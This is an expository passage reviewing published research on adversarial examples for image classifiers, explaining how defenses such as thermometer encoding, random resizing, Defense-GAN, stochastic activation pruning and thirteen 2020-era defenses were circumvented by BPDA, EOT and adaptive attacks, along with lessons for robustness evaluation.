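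Many defenses apply a preprocessor $g$ to the image and then an ordinary classifier $f$. Designers want $g(x)$ to look almost the same as $x$, so the simplest stand-in is a function that does nothing, with a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and applies the step to 0.53. After a few steps in the same direction, the pixel value passes 0.55 and the defense starts rounding it to 0.6. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) shows that this takes little work for JPEG compression. The code compresses and decompresses the image in the forward pass and leaves the gradient unchanged in the backward pass.

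If the identity function approximates the layer poorly, the attacker can use any differentiable function that approximates it more closely for the backward pass. Each step is still slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass must use the real layer, because the loss must come from the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding.

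#### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from Goodfellow's argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. To break this linearity, they replaced each pixel value $x$ with $l$ values, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. PGD can't follow a gradient through the jumps between levels, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack for the encoded values, called logit-space projected gradient ascent. At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, it reduced a network with thermometer encoding to 50% accuracy. They then used the same attack for adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy. The best previous result under a white-box attack was 50.00%.

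The paper's own results contained a clue that something was wrong. Adversarial examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. This attack used no knowledge of the encoding, yet it was more effective than one that used full knowledge of it.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

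For 0.66, the ten values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives 1111110000. The paper says to round down, but that must be a slip, since it would give all zeros. The ramp has a derivative of 1 for the first six values and 0 for the rest.

1. Encode the image with the real thermometer encoding, run the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every encoded value.
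3. For each pixel value, add up the gradients for the encoded values that are currently 1. This sum is the approximate gradient.
4. Take a PGD step on the pixel values, clip the result to the budget and repeat.

The approximation is crude. For example, if a pixel value rises from 0.66 to 0.71, only the seventh encoded value changes, and the sum omits that value. The attack still reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0% at the original budget of 0.031, and to 1% at half that budget, 0.015.

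When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under Buckman and colleagues' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explained that the network had not learned to resist a stronger attack because Buckman and colleagues had trained it on examples generated with their own, comparatively weak one.

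### Expectation over Transformation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defense that needs no training at all. It enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. An image of width $r$ has $332 - r$ possible positions in each direction, so the number of possible patterns is

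$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332 - r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its defense against an attacker who didn't know about the randomization, one who prepared for a single fixed pattern, and one who prepared for 21 fixed patterns at once. The third attacker was the most successful. On Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, that attacker left 62.9% accuracy with the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack, 81.3% with DeepFool, which is also iterative, and 32.8% with the one-step fast gradient sign method. These figures cover only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

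Xie and colleagues recognized that an attacker who considered all 12,528 patterns would be stronger. They called such an attack "computationally impossible" because making every pattern fail at once would take an extremely long time, and added that it "may not even converge".

Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense also came second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). It scored 0.924, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and placed 56th. The score was an average over 156 attacks also used against the other entries, so it is weak evidence of how the defense would fare against an attacker who studied it.

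Such an attacker doesn't have to work through all 12,528 patterns. Athalye had introduced a method called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, with other colleagues in 2017. It optimizes the classifier's average output over all the random transformations $t$ that the defense might draw from its distribution $T$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

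The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by averaging the gradients for a few random transformations, drawing new ones for each step. Developers train networks in much the same way, estimating the gradient at each step from a small batch of images instead of the whole training set. Xie and colleagues had used the same 21 patterns throughout, and the resulting changes to the image were overfitted to those patterns.

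With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. They counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image in all ten runs. Their perturbation budget was 0.031, slightly smaller than the budget of about 0.039 (10 steps on the 255-step brightness scale) used to obtain the 32.8% figure. They gave no figure for the defense combined with an adversarially trained network, the version that had done so well in the contest.

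"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also objects in general to threat models that limit the attacker's computing power. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one defense and one second for another, the extra time does not make the first defense more robust.

### Input transformations, PixelDefend and LID

Some defenses combined several obstacles, so the attackers combined their methods. Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five ways of altering an ImageNet picture before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, reducing color levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and smoothly filling the gaps, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of other pictures. The best kept over 60% accuracy. Guo and colleagues considered it crucial that an attacker couldn't know the random choices in advance.

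Athalye and colleagues broke cropping and rescaling with EOT alone, and color reduction and JPEG with BPDA alone. They combined the two methods against gap filling and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five transformations. The designers told them that quilting might do better if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked, but this would be a different threat model.

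PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is. Before classification, it searches near the input for a more probable image, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. They thought that attacking the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to obtain them. BPDA, which avoids differentiating through the search, reduced accuracy to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

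LID needed neither method. Xingjun Ma and colleagues had estimated it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between an image and its $k$ nearest neighbors, measured in the network's inner layers:

$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

If an image's four nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had higher LIDs than natural images, so the detector used LID to flag them. Ma and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that included a term to lower the LID, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient descent was failing to lower the LID. The gradient depends on the current nearest neighbors, but these can change as the attack alters the image.

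They ignored the detector instead of repairing this attack, and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner had done the same to transfer attacks to distilled networks. Within a budget of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

### Why Defense-GAN held out

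Pouya Samangouei and colleagues claimed in *Defense-GAN* (2018) that their method was effective against both white-box and black-box attacks. It relies on a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Part of a GAN is a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image that resembles the training data. Defense-GAN searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that one instead:

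$$\hat{f}(x) = f\left(G(z^*)\right), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|$$

A generator trained only to draw digits should not be able to reproduce the adversarial changes. The search runs many gradient-descent steps from several random starting points, so an attacker who differentiates through it gets a very long chain of derivatives. The designers had tried this using the Carlini–Wagner attack, with no limit on the size of the change. It succeeded at most 30% of the time, and less than 5% against their strongest version.

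For such cases, Athalye and colleagues proposed reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defense leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. There is then no need to differentiate through the defense. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice for $h$ is the generator itself, and the attacker minimizes

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

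where a small $\ell$ means that the classifier gives the wrong label. The gradient passes through the generator only once. This always found an adversarial example, and the average $\ell_2$ change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. So the generator could draw adversarial digits after all.

These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they did not defeat the real one, partly because its search is only approximate. Given an image that the generator can produce exactly, the search often settles on a slightly different one, which the classifier may label correctly.

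Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA and reduced accuracy from a claimed 96% to 55%. They allowed an $\ell_2$ change of 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. That is nearly three times the average change that fools an undefended classifier, so Defense-GAN offered some resistance to this attack.

In his award talk, Carlini presented a full break as an open challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, reported one in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched among generated images, but added small random shifts:

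$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the length of the shift, and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the classifier gets the true label $y$ wrong. The attack combines reparameterization with EOT. It searches for a generated image that the classifier gets wrong on average even after a small random shift, so it matters less if Defense-GAN's search ends slightly off target. With the settings and budget that had previously left accuracy at 55%, this attack reduced it to 3%. Because Athalye and colleagues had not used the settings Defense-GAN's designers recommended, Jalal and colleagues tried those too, and accuracy fell to 5%.

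### Five warning signs

Designers could have noticed several of these problems in their own results. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense is masking its gradients.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Xie and colleagues' figures showed this pattern, although the iterative attacks they used look for the smallest possible change, which makes the comparison uneven.
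2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with full knowledge can always ignore it, so knowing more should never hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change don't always succeed. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, so any failure is the attack's fault. Defense-GAN and LID both showed this sign.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't. The test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
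5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case. Many designers of randomized defenses still began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defense did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cited eight papers that did this and gave a counterexample.

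Their counterexample was parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or inner layers, in amounts learned during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, some with the noise and some without. After ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with noise in the weights. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, as in EOT, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They found the same pattern with other placements of the noise and with a second type of network.

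A single counterexample shows that a defense can pass all five checks and still appear robust only because its gradients are masked. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the checks, but warned that even this might not catch every case. Athalye and colleagues had already described EOT as the way to attack randomized defenses in the same paper that listed the five signs, so designers who used only the checklist had adopted just the easier part of that paper.

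### Rebuilding the defenses, and one mistake

Only four of the nine defenses had complete public source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper: adversarial training, LID, the input transformations, and random resizing and padding. The researchers had to rebuild some of the others from their descriptions, as Carlini and Wagner had done with the detectors. According to Carlini, they guarded against mistakes by first reproducing the designers' results under the original, weaker attacks and then showing the designers the new attacks. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues could still have made mistakes, but noted that all of their own code was public.

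They had got one wrong. Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, randomly switches off neurons, usually those with small values. In a layer of $m$ neurons with values $h_1, \dots, h_m$, it makes $r$ random draws, and neuron $j$ stays on if at least one of them selects it:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance of selecting the neuron in a single draw, and $q_j$ is its overall chance of staying on. SAP divides each remaining neuron's value by its $q_j$ to make up for the missing ones. Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, who designed it, recommended setting $r = m$ and averaging the network's output over many runs. They had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step.

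Carlini left out the averaging when he rebuilt the defense. Without it, the network could not reach the designers' reported accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images, so he doubled $r$. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a neuron of average size then stays on about 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the rebuilt defense switched off far fewer neurons than the original. An EOT attack with ten random draws per step reduced this weaker version's accuracy to 0%.

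Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the same attack did not work on the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. They then looked for signs of masking and found that adversarial examples made against the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, so a black-box attack again succeeded more often than a white-box one.

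This suggested using BPDA. They ran the network with SAP but computed the gradients as if SAP had pruned no neurons, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They cautioned that BPDA does not always help, since its gradients are deliberately wrong and often weaken an attack.

Dhillon and Carlini wrote that nobody would have found the mistake if both teams hadn't released their code. They added that the need to double $r$ should have been warning enough. SAP turned out to be broken, but for two years the published evidence for this had come from a defense that SAP's designers never proposed.

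## The thirteen defenses re-examined in 2020

By 2020, most designers of defenses accepted that they should test their own work with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses had been tested this way by their designers in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by the time they wrote. They then took thirteen recent defenses and circumvented all of them, exposing weaknesses that the designers' own adaptive attacks had missed.

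"Nearly all" slightly overstates the share in this sample. According to Tramèr and colleagues' own summaries, the designers of nine of the thirteen defenses had published an analysis of adaptive attacks, still about twice the share in 2018. All thirteen teams also published their code or supplied it on request, whereas in 2017 the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released theirs.

### Choosing the defenses and recording the failures

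Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry considered only defenses that had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They had more choice than Athalye and colleagues, who in 2018 took every white-box defense that a single conference had accepted and that came without a proof. The thirteen therefore show that many kinds of defense failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail. A reviewer also pointed out that Tramèr and colleagues had mostly left out defenses based on adversarial training.

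Tramèr et al. stated that they had reported every defense they initially selected and had not picked any by outcome. Some of the thirteen failed in similar ways, an overlap the researchers' selection rule would have excluded if they had known about it in advance.

All the designers had claimed white-box robustness, and the new attacks used each team's chosen measure of change. Another reviewer, a security researcher, wanted to know more precisely what the attacker could obtain in each case, such as training data, gradients, scores or only labels. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't change the result, because the designers had already assumed that the attacker would know the whole model.

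Earlier attack papers mostly presented only the attack that finally worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was partly why designers kept reusing old adaptive attacks without changing them to fit the new defense. So for each defense, they described what had made them suspicious in its paper and code, and which of their attempts failed and which worked.

One of the thirteen defenses, based on generative classifiers, runs three networks, combines four terms into a score for each label, and rejects images with unusual scores. A random search with a few thousand tries unexpectedly reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. This happened because the defense was random enough to misclassify even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

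They wanted a more reliable attack, so they compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between labels. Attacking that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%, but the detector still caught 10% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST. Minimizing the detector's statistic directly was slow and didn't work. They then altered each image until the network's internal values matched those of a natural image from another category, which succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. They admitted that they had at first overlooked this simpler attack.

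### k-Winners-Take-All

This defense changes every layer of the network so that it keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces the values 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, and $k$ is 1. The next layer receives 5.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 5.1, the next layer receives 0, 5.1 and 0. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, every layer kept the largest 10% of its values, so the output jumped repeatedly as the image changed.

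The designers intended this effect, writing that their function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". If the defense had worked, it would have contradicted Athalye and colleagues, who had treated hidden gradients as a flaw. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the designers reported 50.0% accuracy with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

They had argued that the strongest black-box attack was to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. But two networks with the same design can represent images quite differently, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack will rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

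Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's output as they changed an image by up to 0.1% in a random direction. The output stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again. The gradient at an image describes only the flat stretch around it, not the jumps at either end.

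An attacker can detect the jumps by comparing points that are further apart. Suppose the loss is 1.0 when a pixel value is below 0.503 and 1.4 when it is above. At 0.500 the gradient is zero, but the loss at 0.510 is 0.4 higher than at 0.490, so the attacker should raise the pixel value. To do this for all 3,072 values at once, the attacker can add random noise to the image and give each noise pattern a weight according to how much it raises the loss. A standard estimate is

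$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\right]\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is a noise pattern with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $M$ is the number of noisy images. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average gradient in this spirit, using 20,000 random perturbations for each of 100 steps, or two million noisy images for every image they attacked. (They described the method as finite differences, meaning comparisons of the loss as above, but the formula they printed averages the gradients at the noisy points. It isn't clear which version they ran.)

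The accuracy of networks using k-Winners-Take-All fell from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training, and to 0% without it. A network of the same type keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of that robustness.

### The Odds are Odd

The designers of this detector expected random noise to change the network's output much more for adversarial examples than for natural images. If $y$ is the label the network gives and $i$ is any other label, the detector computes

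$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any $i$. The term $s_2$ is the lead of label $y$ over label $i$ on the image itself, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead once the detector adds noise. Their sum is therefore the part of the lead that noise removes.

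Suppose the detector rejects an image if noise reduces its lead by more than 4. For a natural image of a cat, noise might reduce the lead from 10 to 8, a drop of 2, so the detector accepts it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label and stops just after the flip. The resulting image is unusually fragile, and noise might reduce its lead from 0.5 to −6, a drop of 6.5. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the model classifies its image with unusually high confidence, and noise might reduce the lead from 40 to 25, a drop of 15. The detector rejects both adversarial images.

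The designers had also tested PGD combined with EOT, which averages over a defense's random choices. The combined attack makes the wrong label more stable under noise but leaves its lead abnormally large. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

An adversarial example that resembles a natural image in both respects should get past the detector. To make one, Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another category and used PGD to minimize

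$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

When all the logits match, the lead matches too. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each image, caught only 10%, because with ten tests it needed more lenient thresholds to keep the same rate of false alarms. When the attackers applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none of the images, so it flagged natural images more often than adversarial ones. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

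### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message even if some of its bits arrive wrong. This defense assigns each category a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each bit. If the codeword for "cat" begins 1, 0, 1, the first and third networks should output 1 for a cat and the second should output 0. The defense chooses the category whose codeword best fits the outputs. Because each network learns a different task, the designers hoped that an image that fooled one would not fool the others.

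The defense's designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure can't reflect real robustness, because at that budget an attacker can turn every photograph into the same gray square, and whatever label the defense gives that square will be right for only one of the ten categories. Because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew, the designers concluded that the defense was not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it was, because accuracy should have fallen to zero.

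They found the cause in the code. After each network, the code squeezed the output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied the softmax (which exponentiates its inputs) and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. Part of this amounts to

$$g(y) = \log(\exp(y))$$

which is just $y$. But computers have to store the intermediate value. If $y$ is 100, $\exp(y)$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, more than an ordinary 32-bit number can hold. If $y$ is −110, it is about $10^{-48}$, which the computer rounds to zero, and zero has no finite logarithm. An operation that does nothing on paper can therefore destroy the gradient, much as the softmax did after defensive distillation.

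Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps, which were a few lines of arithmetic, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran each attack from five random starting points, and counted a success at any step instead of only the last, which brought accuracy below 5%. The main fix was removing the arithmetic, though they also warned that transfer attacks and gradients can both mislead.

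### Consistent loss functions

In these cases, the attacker's search got stuck or ended on images that were easy to detect. An attack can also fail because its loss function measures the wrong thing, even when the search succeeds in raising that loss. Tramèr and colleagues called a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack.

They explained the problem with a defense called asymmetrical adversarial training. It has a detector for each category, adversarially trained to give low scores to altered images from other categories. In one version, the defense returns the category whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if even that score is low. The designers attacked it by maximizing

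$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $h_i$ is the score from detector $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. Suppose the image shows a cat, the cat detector gives it 5, and the dog detector is next with 2. If the attacker finds a change that raises both scores by 10, the loss goes up from 2 to 12. But the cat detector now gives 15, so the defense still answers "cat". Even a perfect optimizer, one that always finds the highest loss within the budget, might return this image. More steps, random restarts or better gradients wouldn't help.

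Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong label $t$ and maximized

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x') & \text{if this difference is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. For the label "dog", the loss starts at −3 and doesn't change if both scores rise together. It only improves when the dog detector gains on the highest of the others. Once "dog" is safely ahead, the attack raises its score further so that the defense won't reject the image. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result, which they called a multi-targeted attack. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

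In another version of the defense, an ordinary classifier assigns the label and only the detector for that label checks the image. The designers attacked this version with a loss that first caused a misclassification, then raised the highest score among all the wrong labels' detectors, even if that detector was for a different label than the one the classifier had assigned. This used part of the perturbation budget on detectors that would never check the image. By targeting one label at a time, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

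They had expected this defense to survive because it was simple, it showed no sign of gradient masking, and its designers had written an attack specifically for it. Doubling the number of PGD steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the new figures may be close to the true ones.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. A defense called EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew that an attacker only needs to fool two of them. The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

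### Results for all thirteen

Unless otherwise noted, the table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. The original figure for the defense with a new training loss comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which tested that defense separately.

| Defense | What it does | Original evaluation | Found in 2020 |
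|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% with adversarial training | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detects images whose logits shift under noise | Detects 71.4% | Detects 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Scores labels with a generative model and rejects unusual scores | Above 0% even at a budget of 25/255 | At most 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | Median of 14.8 pixels is enough |
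| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Trains with a different loss | 31.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each predict one bit | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their less likely labels | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at the same budget |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
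| Temporal dependency | Detects altered speech by transcribing part of the recording separately | Attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the change | Attack always succeeds |
| Mixup inference | Mixes the image with others and averages the outputs | About 57% with adversarial training | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
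| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses an adversarially trained detector for each label | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tests the image with noise and with an attack of its own | PGD succeeds 8.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1 | 0%, with none detected |

The speech recognition and Fourier defenses made almost no difference to how much an attack had to change the input. The attack on speech recognition needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system. The attack on the Fourier defense needed to change 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

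The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues left open the possibility that some of the ideas behind the defenses were useful. When they attacked ME-Net's network without its preprocessing, they still couldn't get accuracy below 10%, although its designers had trained it only on masked and reconstructed images. Training on such images seems to make a network somewhat more robust. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the adversarially trained network it was applied to kept 42.5% without it, so the mixing contributed very little.

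### Errors of method

Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques such as BPDA in 2018, but every attack by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 used methods that researchers already knew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how designers applied those methods. This is the paper's most useful finding, because it means the designers could usually have found the same failures before publishing. A reviewer nevertheless counted the lack of new attacks as a weakness.

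Ensemble diversity needed no adaptive attack at all. Its designers had run several attacks, but three of them were nearly the same method, and each took only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues started with the designers' own code, which gave 48% accuracy, and changed the settings:

1. Making the steps three times larger reduced accuracy to 26%.
2. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%.
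3. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points reduced it to 7%.
4. Adding an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and moves back toward the original reduced it to 5%, and repeating this attack reduced it to 0%.

Only the attack in the last step was unavailable when the designers published their defense, and they could have found that accuracy was 7% without it.

Other designers chose suitable techniques but applied them incorrectly or incompletely. For mixup inference, the designers ran several attacks that each did not account for the random mixing, then averaged the resulting images. Averaging the gradients at every step works much better. For ME-Net, the designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction but did not average over the random choice of missing pixels. Adding EOT, with 40 random draws per step, reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues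 also tried a more careful use of BPDA that approximated only the reconstruction, not the masking, but it did slightly worse.

Training with a weak attack also reduced robustness. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network keeps at least 40% with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way two years earlier.

Turning a Weakness into a Strength evaluated its detector with an unusually elaborate attack. The detector checks that an image's label survives random noise and that a short attack can change it, as it can for most natural images. To defeat both checks, the evaluation combined four loss terms and used BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimize all four at once. They also noticed that the paper's version of PGD used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When the network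 is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be smaller than $10^{-5}$, so the attack hardly changes the image.

Their own attack had no combined loss. They made an adversarial example $x'$ that the network misclassified with high confidence, and then looked at images on the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Images near $x'$ keep their label when noise is added, but that label is too hard to change. Nearer the boundary between labels, the label is easy to change, but noise changes it too. An image somewhere between them often passes both checks. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image and sometimes missed the right value, which could be below 0.0001. A binary search found it faster, and accuracy fell to 0%.

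Tramèr and colleagues sorted the attack methods that worked into six themes. The numbers in brackets show how many of the thirteen defenses each theme applied to.

- Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing (7).
- Find the parts that matter most and target those (6).
- Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler, such as one particular wrong label (6).
- Make sure the loss function is consistent (5).
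- Try different search methods and settings (5).
- When combining a defense with adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack (3).

The main advice in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" is to keep attacks simple and add a component only when a simpler attack fails, because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack didn't work.

Designers still need a way to tell when their attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), including three of the same authors, proposed a test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*: plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. For a given image, the designer keeps the network's inner layers but replaces the last layer with one that has only two labels. The designer trains this new layer to give one label to slightly altered copies of the image and the other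 to copies at the very edge of the budget. If the layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy at the edge is an adversarial example. If the attack can't find any adversarial example for this modified network, its failure against the original network isn't evidence that the original is robust.

The original evaluations of eleven defenses failed this test, out of thirteen that were a different set from the thirteen re-examined in 2020. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An attack that passes the test may still be too weak to break the real defense, so passing doesn't show that an evaluation is sound.

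### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues went further and concluded from their results that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defense. None of their six themes applied to more than seven of the thirteen defenses. They also argued, in what they called an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the network's final logits very finely would make every gradient zero or undefined and stop naive gradient-based attacks. An attacker could still estimate the gradient by comparing outputs, or remove the rounding.

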